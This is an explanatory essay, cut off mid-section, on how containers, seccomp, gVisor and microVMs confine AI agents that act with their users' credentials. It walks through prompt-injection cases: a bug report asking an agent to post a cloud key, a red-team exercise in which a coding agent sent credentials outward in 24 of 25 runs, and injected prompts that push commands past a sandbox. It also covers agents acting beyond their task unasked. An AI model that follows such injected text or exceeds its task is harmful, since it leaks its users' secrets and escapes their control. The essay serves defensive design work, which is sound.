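# Containers, MicroVMs and System-Call Filters as Confinement for AI Agents That Act for Their Users

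## What containers, system-call filters and microVMs were built to stop

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can do to the machine it runs on. Containers, system-call filters and microVMs are three ways to make one. Cloud companies use them to run many customers' programs on the same servers, and browser makers use them to keep a malicious web page away from the rest of a visitor's computer. Since 2025 software developers have also used them to confine AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files and calling online services. Such an agent usually acts for a user, with some of that user's permissions and on that user's files.

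Every sandbox is built on a threat model, which is a view of who the attacker is, what needs protection and what counts as failure. A sandbox can fully satisfy its threat model and still do little about a danger its designers didn't consider. The designers of the common tools mostly described their threat models in patches, manuals and conference papers, and most did so before there were AI agents to confine.

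### The kernel and its system calls

An operating system such as Linux has a core program, the kernel, which controls the processor, memory, disks and network. The processor enforces restrictions on every other program, which can do almost nothing by itself except calculate with the contents of its own memory. To open a file, send data over a network or start another program, it must ask the kernel by making a system call. The program puts a number identifying the service into one of the processor's registers and the details of the request into others, then transfers control to the kernel. The kernel checks the request, carries it out or refuses it, and returns control to the program.

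The kernel ordinarily checks permissions by user account, so a program can open anything the user who started it can open, even if it doesn't need to. Security writers call this ambient authority.

System calls also matter to an attacker because each one is a way into the kernel's own code. The kernel is a very large program, written mostly in C, and a bug in it can give an ordinary program control of the whole machine. The *Security Model* of gVisor, a sandbox described below, calls such bugs the most common form of exploit. Its example is Dirty Cow, a since-patched timing flaw in Linux's memory management that let an unprivileged program take control of a page of memory belonging to the system.

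The host is the machine and operating system outside the sandbox. The sandbox enforces an isolation boundary between the host and the confined code. An escape occurs when confined code gains access to the host that the boundary should have denied.

### Containers

A container is a group of processes that the kernel gives a private view of the machine. Containers rely mainly on two kernel features, namespaces and control groups. Namespaces give the group its own file tree, process list and network interfaces. A process cannot request a file that has no name in its namespace. Control groups cap the memory, processor time and other resources that the group can use. Docker, whose software made containers popular, creates both for each new container and describes namespaces as "the first and most straightforward form of isolation".

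The threat model is older than Docker. *Jails*, by Kamp and Watson, described a forerunner of containers for FreeBSD, another Unix-like system. Traditional Unix divides users into root, an all-powerful account, and everyone else, which makes it awkward to hand over part of a server to someone the owner does not fully trust. Kamp and Watson wrote that this becomes "nightmarish" when several parties also distrust one another. Kamp's *Confining the omnipotent root* explained that an owner could give a stranger root inside one compartment without endangering the machine, and that the most popular use was for internet servers. The host and the other tenants therefore needed protection from a tenant, or from whoever had broken into a tenant's server. The confinement failed if root access inside a compartment gave the attacker power outside it.

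Linux containers follow the same model and have the same weak point, since every container on a machine shares the host's kernel. Docker lists four things to review, starting with the kernel's own security, followed by the attack surface of Docker's background service, loopholes in a container's configuration, and how the kernel's extra hardening features interact with containers. When Amazon Web Services (AWS) built Lambda, which has run customers' programs on demand since 2014, its engineers rejected containers. One of them recalls in Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) that containers were fast and economical but did not isolate customers strongly enough from one another.

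### Seccomp, and what a filter can check

Seccomp, short for secure computing, restricts the system calls that a process may make. The kernel developer Andrea Arcangeli proposed it in January 2005 for his own business, Cpushare, through which owners of Linux machines would sell idle processor time to strangers, whose programs would run on those machines. LWN's *Securely renting out your CPU with Linux* noted that without strong security, the result could be a network of hijacked machines.

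Arcangeli (2005), in *seccomp for 2.6.11-rc1-bk8*, proposed a very small patch that let a process irrevocably switch itself into a mode with four permitted system calls: read, write, exit and the call that returns from a signal handler. The kernel killed the process if it tried any other call. A stranger's program could therefore compute and exchange data over connections that the owner's software had already opened for it, but it could not open files.

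Other developers objected that Linux already had ptrace, which let one process monitor and restrict another's system calls. Arcangeli preferred his patch because a reader could check it at a glance. In a February 2005 reply to David Wagner, who had helped design the earlier sandbox Janus, Arcangeli compared the confined program to one running on a distant server. The owner's software had to validate everything the program sent, much as the kernel validates the arguments of a system call.

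Cpushare never became popular, and *Seccomp and sandboxing* (Corbet, 2009) reports that by 2009 Linus Torvalds was asking whether anybody used seccomp. Google then adopted it for its Chrome browser to defend against a different attacker, one who exploits the code that interprets web pages. That code is large, and history suggested that it would never be free of security bugs. *Chromium's seccomp Sandbox* (ImperialViolet, 2009) explains that the team therefore planned for the case in which an attacker already had an exploit. The four calls seccomp allowed were too few for a browser, so the Chrome developers wanted to choose which calls to permit.

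The discussion that followed shows how limited the goal was. James Morris complained that yet another scheme was taking shape "without a well-formed threat model". Ingo Molnar, who favoured a filter based on the kernel's tracing code, answered that such objections applied to whole-system security, and that the goal here was only "to restrict execution in very brutal but still performant ways".

Linux's current mechanism lets a developer write a small filter program that the kernel runs at each system call. The filter receives the call's number and raw arguments. When a program opens a file named notes.txt, for example, the filter receives the memory address of that name, not the text itself. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, a filter cannot follow such an address. This restriction is deliberate, because if the filter did read the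 name, another thread of the same program could change it after the check but before the kernel used it. That race had undermined earlier sandboxes of this type.

A filter can thus stop a program from opening any file. It can usually allow reading and block writing, because the system call passes that choice as a plain number, but it cannot allow access to notes.txt while blocking access to the private key in the same folder.

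A system-call filter is even less able to identify the account a program is using. When a program uploads a document over a connection that is already open, the filter receives the number for "write", a number for the connection, a memory address and a length. Those values can be identical whether the document is going to the user's own storage account or a stranger's. The system call also doesn't record whether the user wanted the upload.

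Seccomp can also forward selected calls to a supervising program. If the supervisor copies the arguments before it decides, it can recover a file's name or a network destination while avoiding the race. It still can't tell why the program made the call. "System call filtering isn't a sandbox," the kernel's developers write. They describe it as a tool for exposing less of the kernel, which others can use to build sandboxes.

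### User-space kernels

A seccomp filter limits which system calls a program can make to the host's kernel. gVisor, which Google released as open source in 2018, puts another kernel between the program and the host's. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program written in Go that implements Linux's system calls. gVisor diverts every call from the confined program to the Sentry and passes none directly to the host. The Sentry needs some services from the host's kernel, but its developers limit it to a short list of calls.

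gVisor's developers describe it as extra defence against untrusted code that exploits kernel bugs. They use a policy, *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, to decide which bugs deserve a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw. They grade attackers by how much they control at the start, from someone who can only send network traffic to the sandbox up to someone with full control of the host. In the central case, between those extremes, an attacker who has root inside the sandbox but no say over its configuration manages to run code on the host. Bugs that let an attacker read a host file the configuration did not expose, crash the host or break into a neighbouring sandbox also qualify for a CVE. Bugs whose harm stays within one sandbox generally do not.

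### MicroVMs

A virtual machine is an imitation computer that runs a complete operating system with its own kernel, called the guest kernel. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, sets up the machine and imitates its disks and network cards. Special processor features keep the guest separate from the host. On a Linux host, a part of the host's kernel called KVM manages these features.

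Conventional virtual machine monitors are nearly as complex as operating systems. QEMU, a common one, has more than 1.4 million lines of code. AWS first ran Lambda on traditional virtual machines, then built Firecracker, a monitor with about 50,000 lines, in a language that rules out many memory errors. Firecracker is smaller because it has fewer features. Each microVM has a network device, a disk device and a keyboard with one button, for reset. A microVM starts in less than 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory overhead, so one server can run thousands of them and AWS can run each customer program in its own microVM.

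The threat model is that of a cloud provider with many customers. Amazon Science puts the number of Lambda customers in the hundreds of thousands. AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* describes a customer's workload as both "sacred" and "malicious". AWS must not touch it, and must defend everything else against it. Any customer could be the attacker, and the defense fails if a customer's code reaches the host or another customer. The model leaves it to customers what their programs do with their own data inside their own microVMs.

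### One file, three routes

The designs are easiest to compare by following a single request through each. Suppose a confined program opens notes.txt, a file the user has made available to it.

When a program in a container asks to open a file, the host's kernel handles the request. If there is a seccomp filter, the kernel runs it first, and the filter allows the call because almost every useful program needs to open files. The kernel then looks up the name in the container's own file tree, checks permissions and returns a handle, a small number that the program uses for later reads and writes. An attacker who wants a host file outside that tree must find a configuration mistake or a bug, possibly just one, in the kernel code that the container can reach.

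Under gVisor the call goes to the Sentry. In the stricter configurations the Sentry cannot open files on the host, so it asks a companion process called the Gofer, which manages the container's files, to open the file and return a handle. A setting called directfs lets the Sentry open files itself. To reach the rest of the host, an attacker must exploit the Sentry and then get through a second layer, the namespaces and seccomp filter that Linux uses to confine the Sentry. The developers say they designed gVisor so that an exploit against the Sentry alone is not enough to escape.

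In a Firecracker microVM, the guest kernel handles the request to read notes.txt. It finds the file on a virtual disk, which may be a single large file on the host. If the contents of notes.txt aren't already in memory, the guest kernel requests blocks from the virtual disk device, and Firecracker reads the matching part of the large file. The host's kernel never handles the name notes.txt. An attacker needs control of the guest system to work on the virtual devices directly, and must then find a flaw in Firecracker's code or in KVM.

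Developers differ on how much safer microVMs are. Prasakis (2026), who built a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, argues in *SideKernel* that the host's kernel is out of reach, so an attacker would have to break out through the monitor. gVisor's developers are more cautious. They point out that some device-emulation code can run inside the host's kernel, where it may be more complicated than a simple system call, and they warn against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system more secure by itself. They seem right about the host's kernel, because KVM is part of it. But that does not change the usual ranking of microVMs above plain containers, which is based on how much host code each exposes.

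The ranking applies only to files that nobody shared. If someone did share a file, the program gets a handle to it by any of the three routes. Under gVisor's policy, it is explicitly "intended behavior" for a confined program to read a host folder that the configuration exposes.

### Sandboxes for a single program

Landlock, bubblewrap and Seatbelt are lighter tools that confine one program on an ordinary computer, along with whatever that program starts. The program still runs on the host's kernel, which enforces the rules. These tools protect the system and the rest of the user's files from a program that has a bad bug or turns out to be malicious. They fail if the program reaches something its policy forbids.

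Landlock lets a Linux process restrict its own access and that of its descendants without administrator rights. Its rules cover parts of the file tree and, in newer kernels, network ports. It can therefore let a process read one folder, write to another and touch nothing else, which a seccomp filter cannot do. Bubblewrap starts a program inside fresh namespaces and gives it a file tree assembled from chosen folders. Seatbelt is the macOS counterpart, in which Apple's kernel applies a written policy to a process. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, according to the survey of such products in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026).

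Fast start-up is part of the attraction, because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute and the delays add up. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) combine Landlock with seccomp in a sandbox for agents, which they report starts in about 6 milliseconds. They put bubblewrap and a similar launcher at about 30 milliseconds, Firecracker at roughly 100, gVisor at roughly 200, and Docker without administrator's rights at roughly 300.

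Containers and system-call filters rely on the host kernel being secure. Wang and Zheng assume that the confined process may run code or read data that an attacker has influenced, but they exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model. A microVM puts a second kernel between the confined process and the host. Prasakis still declines to rank Seatbelt against a microVM, saying that the answer depends on the threat model and would need its own study.

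### Janus and the user's own programs

Even before AI agents, sandboxes were used to confine more than strangers' code. Janus, the sandbox presented in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996), was designed to confine programs that users had installed and started themselves. Web browsers of the time passed downloaded documents to helper applications, such as the viewer ghostview for PostScript files or a video player for film clips. These helpers were big, buggy and not written to handle malicious input. A malicious document could take one over and gain every privilege of the user's account.

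The group at Berkeley saw that protecting the system from its users did not help here. The operating system's normal checks might stop an intruder from spreading to other accounts, but the intruder would already have harmed the user. The group required that someone in full control of a helper be able to harm only its display window, its temporary files and other short-lived objects, and they explicitly included the user's own files among the things to protect.

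Janus ran as a separate process and used the Solaris operating system's tracing facility to pause the helper at each system call that mattered. It refused any call that its policy did not explicitly allow. Under the sample policy, a helper had full use of one temporary folder and could read certain shared libraries and configuration files elsewhere. Its only network connection was to the user's display, and this went through a proxy because a program with free access to the display could interfere with other windows. Janus was about 2,100 lines long. gVisor's developers later noted two common weaknesses in sandboxes that trace and authorize calls on Linux. An approved call still runs in the host's kernel, with whatever bugs that kernel has, and a program with several threads can change a call's arguments after the check.

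The five viewers and players that the researchers tried all worked normally. Ordinary command shells worked too, and showed no sign of confinement unless someone tried to break the policy. Janus could therefore confine programs that run commands, as agents do, but Goldberg and colleagues described it as inherently limited to programs with no legitimate need for many privileges. They wanted to extend it to whole browsers, and expected a browser's need for wider network access to cause the most difficulty.

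An AI agent fails that test at nearly every point. A PostScript viewer needs only one document and a window, not the internet or the user's other files and passwords, and nothing it makes has to survive after it closes. A coding agent has to read the user's source code and make lasting changes to it. It must reach the service that runs its language model, as well as package registries and documentation sites, and it often needs credentials to act in the user's name. The user also cannot list in advance what the agent will run. Wang and Zheng give the example of a step that installs packages, which legitimately needs network access, followed by a test run that should no longer have it.

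So Janus confined the user's own program and protected the user's own files. But the attacker was still an outsider, the author of the document, and the program had no reason to use the protected files.

### Five shared assumptions

With some stretching at the edges, the designs above rest on the same five assumptions.

1. What is valuable lies outside the isolation boundary. For Arcangeli it was the machine whose owner had lent out the processor, and for Janus it was the rest of the user's account. AWS does treat a customer's workload as worth protecting, but it protects the workload from neighbours and from AWS, and leaves the customer to worry about the program inside. Once secrets are inside as well, the strength of the wall matters much less. Cohen and Fogel judge that a microVM with cloud credentials in it is not meaningfully more secure than a container with the same credentials.

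2. The confined code has no claim on what is valuable. A video player has no reason to read its user's letters, and a stranger who rents a processor has no right to the owner's files. Designers could therefore refuse by default, as Goldberg and colleagues did, and lose nothing that the program legitimately needed.

3. The permitted channels are narrow. Janus left its helpers a window on the screen, and the first seccomp left a few connections that someone else had opened. Firecracker's network device is narrow only in the sense that it offers an attacker little code to exploit. It can carry any data to any address unless somebody adds a restriction. gVisor's developers likewise leave rules about network destinations to controls outside the sandbox.

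4. Outputs are inert. The result is a picture to look at or a number to check, and the recipient treats it as data. Arcangeli's advice to validate every message depends on there being a recipient who can do so. None of these threat models has an entry for a file that does no harm inside the sandbox and that the user later runs outside it. gVisor's policy expressly excludes writes to a shared host folder from its definition of data exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of data.

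5. Failure means escape. The same policy counts the loss of data as a flaw in gVisor only when the data leaves by a route that the configuration was meant to close. A program that reads the files in its own folder and sends them over a connection it is allowed to use has not escaped, and by the standards in these documents its sandbox has worked.

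## What changes when the confined program acts for its user

Suppose a developer who runs an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug. A customer has reported on the project's public issue tracker that the order history page crashes for anyone who has never bought anything. The agent gets the shop's source code repository, a cloud key to read the server's error logs, and a token for the code-hosting site to submit the fix. The key is the developer's own and also opens everything else in the shop's cloud account. The agent also has network access, because it has to reach its language model and download packages. The developer runs all this inside a microVM.

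Security researchers call this arrangement delegation. The developer lets a program act with some of the developer's own permissions. An ordinary program also gets permissions, but its code determines how it uses them. Here the developer chooses only a goal, and the agent picks the files to open and the commands to run. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that four parties may now be distinct: whoever chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. The code-hosting site can check that the token is valid, but not whether the developer wanted that particular request.

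Much of the agent's authority is ambient, meaning that it comes with the user's account. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares ambient authority to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for the right person. A cloud credential stored in its usual configuration file works in much the same way. Any command that contacts the cloud provider reads the credential automatically, so the agent uses it without deciding to.

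The agent also reads text that strangers wrote, starting with the bug report. Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, occurs when such text contains instructions and the model follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. David C attributes the weakness to the way a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, without separating the recruiter's instructions from the candidate's data.

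Now suppose the bug report contains an accurate account of the crash and a request to post the cloud key in a public comment.

### The bug fix and the five assumptions

The bug fix breaks or weakens every assumption that people made when they designed tools like the microVM around the agent.

They assumed that valuable things lie outside the boundary. The developer's other projects, private mail and saved passwords are still outside, on the host, and the microVM protects them well. But the source code, the key and the token are inside, because the agent can't do the job without them. The shop's servers are physically outside, in a data centre, but anyone who holds the key can reach them.

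The designers could also deny confined code almost all access, because it wasn't entitled to any. The developer can partly do the same, for example by issuing a new key that can only read logs. But the agent legitimately needs the access that remains. It has to read the key to fetch the logs, and the boundary can't distinguish that from reading the key to publish it. Surapani and colleagues likewise point out that a sandbox controls effects on the host but can't determine whether the user's task authorizes an email or file transfer.

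An agent can leak data through the channels it is permitted to use. Wang and Zheng point out that limiting an agent to approved addresses and ports is necessary but not enough, since an attacker's service may share an address with one that the agent needs. The shop's problem is simpler and worse, because the fix and the leaked key would both go to the code-hosting site with the same token.

The agent's output is source code, which the developer's test machine and then the shop's servers will run outside the microVM.

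The remaining assumption, that failure means escape, does not hold here. If the agent posts the key, it uses a connection that the developer allowed and never leaves the microVM. The attacker then uses the key from their own computer. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists this as a separate threat, in which the attacker takes a credential that works for anyone who holds it and replays it from somewhere else. No boundary around the agent affects that replay.

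### The compiler at Tymshare

Programmers met a version of this problem long before there were AI agents. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a story he called nearly true, from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. The staff had changed it to record statistics on which language features people used in a SYSX file called STAT, so they gave it a licence to write files in SYSX.

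SYSX also contained BILL, the file of billing information. A customer who had learned its name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy could not find a line of code to blame. Refusing to write to other directories would have blocked customers who had good reasons to send output there. Refusing only SYSX would have blocked anyone with proper access who might want output there, and nobody had thought of that name when the code was written. A check for BILL alone would have missed the other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update it for every new one. The code for debugging output was correct until the staff added the licence,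 and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Meanwhile, the system's general rule for who could open a file had grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources. Customers who ran it lent it their own permissions, and Tymshare had given it the licence. The programmers meant it to use the licence for statistics and the customer's permissions for debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name and the kind of access wanted, so the compiler, he wrote, "had no way of expressing these intents". The operating system granted the request because authority from either source was enough. Miller and colleagues stress that the compiler used access it was supposed to have, but for the wrong purpose.

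Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler switch between its own authority and the customer's. A request to open BILL on the customer's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority, and the system had other kinds of authority besides access to files. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it.

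A programmer could put the right hat on the compiler because it wrote statistics in one part of its code and debugging output in another. The agent's model has no such parts. It takes in the developer's request, the bug report and the error logs as one text and produces the next command. The process is also probabilistic, as Surapani and colleagues note, so a report that misleads the agent on one run may not mislead it on the next. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" for this reason. He thinks developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk and the damage from this one.

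### A definition that fits agents badly

The label has stuck, but it is less apt than it looks. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, states the classical condition formally. Take a user, a deputy and a privilege, meaning an operation on a particular resource. The deputy is confused when:

1. the user does not have the privilege,
2. the deputy does have it,
3. the user sends the deputy a request, and
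4. as a consequence, the deputy carries out the operation.

At Tymshare, the privilege was permission to write to BILL, and all four conditions held. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same definition and an example with an AI agent. An employee who has no access to the personnel database asks the agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has administrative access, answers.

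The shop's agent, by contrast, does not meet condition 1 if its user is the developer, because the agent has no permission that the developer lacks. The developer may read the key, post comments and even delete the shop's servers. By this definition, the leak of the key was not a case of a confused deputy.

The bug reporter is the person without permission, so one might put the reporter in the user's place in the definition. Conditions 1 and 2 then hold. Condition 3 is doubtful, since the reporter sent nothing to the agent and may not know that it exists. If posting a bug report counts as sending a request, the definition is far too broad, because all four conditions hold even when the agent simply fixes the crash, as the developer wanted. The reporter can't change the shop's source code, but the agent can, and it does so because of the report.

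Gallo deals with a related difficulty by asking who was entitled to *cause* an action. A payment company's customer has no access to the banks' systems but is entitled to cause a payment, so the company that moves the money is not a confused deputy. In his model, each step in a chain may use only permissions passed down from the start of the chain. An agent whose user asked only for a summary of a document could therefore never validly delete files, whatever instructions the document contained. Summaries are an easy case because they need few permissions. The developer's request covers both reading the key and posting on the code-hosting site, which is all an agent needs to publish the key. To prevent that, somebody would have to write permissions that allow a comment about the crash but forbid one containing the key. Gallo leaves open how to translate permissions between systems that describe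 them in different terms.

Siu and colleagues separately define indirect prompt injection as a case where an instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. If the user wants dinner, an agent may therefore use the baking temperature in a stranger's recipe, but it may not follow an instruction there to email the user's data to the stranger. The definition also correctly allows the agent to fix the crash in the bug report but not to publish the key, because only the fix serves the user's task.

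But the verdict now depends entirely on whether the action is judged to serve the task. Their formula for a secure action has two requirements. The action must serve the task, and either its instructions must come from authenticated sources or it must serve the task. Any action that meets the first requirement also meets the second, so the source of the instructions never affects the verdict. In one of their own examples, a recipe page tells the agent which of the user's payment methods to use. They count this as a violation, but it satisfies the formula because the purchase serves the task. They describe the function that judges whether an action serves the task as an ideal that real systems can only approximate.

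Many writers on agents use "confused deputy" more loosely. *Delegation Without Trust* uses it to mean an agent that injected text has manipulated into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." This definition covers the leaked key, but it no longer requires that the user lack permission, which was the one thing an operating system could have checked. Tymshare could have saved its billing records by checking whether the customer had access to BILL. In the case of the leaked key, the same check would pass, because the developer has access to the cloud key.

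Hardy mentions in passing a related problem that is closer to the shop's. Anyone who runs a program lends it their authority, and a Trojan horse uses that authority against them.

### A service that leaks what it was given

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, had already worked through part of that problem. In his setting, a customer gives data to a service, which is a program that somebody else owns. He assumed it was known how to keep the service from accessing anything the customer had not granted. Even then, the service may do its job badly or leak the customer's data to the service's owner. Bad work at least produces wrong results as evidence, while a leak generally leaves the customer with no sign of it. The developer is in the same position. A bad patch may fail a test, but the first sign of a stolen key may be a strange bill from the cloud provider.

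Multi-tenant isolation like Firecracker's mostly addresses the problem that Lampson set aside as solved. He was concerned with what a program does with the data it was given, which such isolation leaves to the customer. Like the developer, Lampson's customer has let the program in and handed over the data on purpose.

Lampson's customer distrusts the owner of the service, while the developer has to distrust anyone whose text the agent reads. The developer's problem is harder to manage, because a developer can choose a reputable vendor but can't choose who files bug reports.

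Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a service to leak its customer's data. The service might write the data to a file in its owner's directory or send it to the owner in a message. It might vary its load on the machine in a pattern that another program could observe, which he called a covert channel because it wasn't intended for communication. It might also encode data in its bill, a legitimate channel that the customer can't close because the owner must get a copy. Forbidding the service to call any other program would do much to prevent leaks, but he judged this total isolation "quite impractical".

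He proposed a rule called masking for channels that have to stay open, under which the customer determines everything the service puts into them. He admitted that letting the customer determine the bill sounds absurd, but purchase orders work that way. The seller publishes its terms, the buyer works out the amount, and the seller can refuse the job.

Masking fails for the bug fix. The agent's legitimate channels carry the patch, the issue comments and the queries to the language model, and a developer who could determine all of these in advance would not need an agent. These channels can also carry far more data than the bill Lampson considered, which he estimated could carry a few bits or tens of bits if suitably restricted. A patch can carry whole files, so it has ample room for a cloud key, which is only a few dozen characters long.

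### What a stronger boundary buys

The developer thus faces two kinds of loss, one from code that escapes and one from an agent that stays where it is. A simple sum puts them together:

expected loss = P(escape) × value outside + P(agent misled or mistaken) × value reachable inside

Prasakis divides the threat model of his microVM sandbox in nearly the same way. His "south boundary" protects the host and any files not shared with the sandbox. His "north boundary", between the sandbox and the network, is meant to keep the shared data from leaving and to stop the agent from attacking outsiders. In the sum, "reachable inside" has to include everything the agent's credentials give access to, wherever it is.

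The numbers in this example are invented. The developer values what is on the host, outside the agent's reach, at 500,000 dollars, and what the agent can reach, mostly through the cloud key, at 200,000 dollars. Over a year of such tasks, the chance of an escape is 1% from a container and 0.1% from a microVM. The chance that the agent gives away or wrecks what it can reach is 5%. Replacing the developer's broad key with one that only reads logs would cut the value of what the agent can reach to 40,000 dollars.

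| Setup | Loss through escape | Loss through a misled or mistaken agent | Expected yearly loss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container, broad key | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| MicroVM, broad key | 500 | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| Perfect boundary, broad key | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Container, narrow key | 5,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| MicroVM, narrow key | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |

Moving from the container to the microVM cuts the loss from escape by 90% but doesn't change the other loss, so the total falls by 30%. A perfect boundary would save only another 500 dollars. The total loss is lower with a plain container and the narrow key than with a perfect boundary and the broad key.

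The 5% is the least certain of these guesses, but there is some evidence on part of it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, reports a benchmark of 27 models in which the attacker controls "content, not code". The injected text presents a forbidden action as something that the user's task requires. The 15 flagship models attempted the action in 19% of trials on average, and the 12 cheaper ones in 60%. Models varied widely within each group, as one flagship never attempted it and two of the cheaper models always did. If the shop's agent had a 10% chance of meeting such text in a year (also an invented figure), its chance of attempting the forbidden action would be about 2% with a flagship model and 6% with a cheaper one. Some attempts would fail, but the choice of model could still change the second term by a factor of three, while the choice of boundary doesn't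 change it.

An agent can also do harm with no attacker involved. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that is asked to order ingredients and, unasked, adds a new pan to the basket because the recipe recommends one. A coding agent might similarly decide that an old database is in the way of its fix. The reason the agent went wrong makes no difference to the sum, and recent threat models reflect a similar view. Prasakis calls the reason immaterial and treats the agent as the adversary. *Airlock* (2026), which describes a sandbox for rogue agents, allows for an adversary that controls the agent from the outset or gains control through untrusted inputs, tools or the model's own behaviour.

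The sum is a simplification because the two probabilities are not independent. Misleading the agent is a likely way for an attacker to get exploit code running inside the sandbox, so an agent that is harder to mislead would lower both terms, while a stronger boundary lowers only the first.

Cohen and Fogel, of the security company Pillar, made their remark about microVMs and containers with the same cloud credentials in February 2026. It is roughly right for the numbers in the top two rows of the table, though some developers would call a 30% reduction meaningful. They advise asking both what a sandbox isolates from and what it isolates *with*, and the remark can be wrong depending on what the sandbox isolates from. If the same agent, with the same broad key, runs on a build server that a large company shares among all its teams, and the value outside the sandbox is 10 million dollars, the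 expected loss is 110,000 dollars with a container and 20,000 with a microVM. The boundary also matters more, in proportion, once the developer has narrowed the key. On the developer's own machine, the microVM then removes almost two thirds of the remaining expected loss.

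## The case for hard barriers built from proven tools

Some engineers would prioritize a hard barrier even for an agent that holds its user's credentials. A language model chooses its actions probabilistically, so training can make a harmful action rare but can't rule it out. A kernel blocks a request for a forbidden file every time, whatever led the model to make it. These engineers therefore want to fix in advance what an agent can reach, using tools that attackers have spent years trying to break.

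Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out this position in May 2026. Its *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do, or "blast radius". Anthropic's engineers say that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance, while the possible damage grows as users give agents more access. They design the containment first, though they still train models to resist attacks.

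Anthropic reports that single prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.7 model about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. When attackers could adapt and try 100 times, they succeeded in 5 to 6% of cases. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Anthropic's coding agent a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also asked it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, the model had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing connection and keeping the credentials out of reach.

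*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) puts the position more bluntly: "the model is not a security boundary". The paper concerns agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many servers. It assumes that an attacker whose injection succeeds can choose all the agent's later actions, and requires every control to hold even then.

### Three products, three barriers

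Anthropic has three main agent products and confines each differently. The designs differ partly in where they run the control loop, the program that sends the conversation to the model, receives the model's next command and has it carried out.

The chat site claude.ai can write and run code for its users in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, where the control loop also runs. Anthropic mounts none of the user's own files in the container, and the container's file system lasts for only one session. gVisor's Sentry handles the system calls, so there is no guest kernel as there is in a virtual machine. Anthropic's network controls and the host's restrictions on the Sentry are outside the Sentry itself. The design suits people who want an answer or a finished file and shouldn't have to supervise commands, but they give up a lasting workspace. Anthropic's engineers describe the threat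 model as a traditional one, in which they protect their own infrastructure and keep tenants apart.

Claude Code is a coding agent that runs on a developer's computer. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before writing files, running commands or using the network. Users approved nearly every request, so Anthropic added the Seatbelt and bubblewrap sandboxes. A sandboxed command can read the developer's files but can write only inside the project folder and, by default, can't connect to the network. The host's kernel enforces these limits, since there is no guest kernel. The control loop runs outside the sandbox and decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic reports that permission prompts fell by 84%.

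This arrangement relies on developers' expertise. They can read shell commands, and many already install packages from strangers several times a week. They also need the agent to work with their own tools. But Cohen and Fogel point out that letting the agent read freely exposes credentials even when the sandbox restricts writing. In a case like the February exercise, the network rule would have to provide most of the protection. Sandboxes are now common in such products, and *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported in October that the competing coding tools Copilot, Codex and Cursor also had them built in.

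Cowork, the third product, does office work for people who may never have used a command line. Anthropic reasoned that such users can't judge whether an exception is safe, so the boundary should be "absolute and always-on". The first version ran in a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel on the user's computer, using Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Anthropic mounted the user's chosen workspace folder and a folder called .claude in the virtual machine, and left credentials on the host. Cowork can also mount a folder as read-only, or allow changes but not deletions, and company administrators can restrict which folders employees may share.

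Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in this design. It enforces two of them outside the guest kernel, so they would still work if the agent gained root access inside the virtual machine. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic kept minimal. In its comparison of the products, Anthropic attributes the workspace's protection to the hypervisor boundary and vsock, a communication channel between a virtual machine and its host.

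### Why the control loop moved out

Cowork's control loop originally ran inside the virtual machine too. No program on the host had the authority to grant an exception, so nobody could trick one into granting it. Claude Code lacks this protection, and Anthropic acknowledges that an injected prompt or a tired user's click can get Claude Code's outer process to run a command outside the sandbox.

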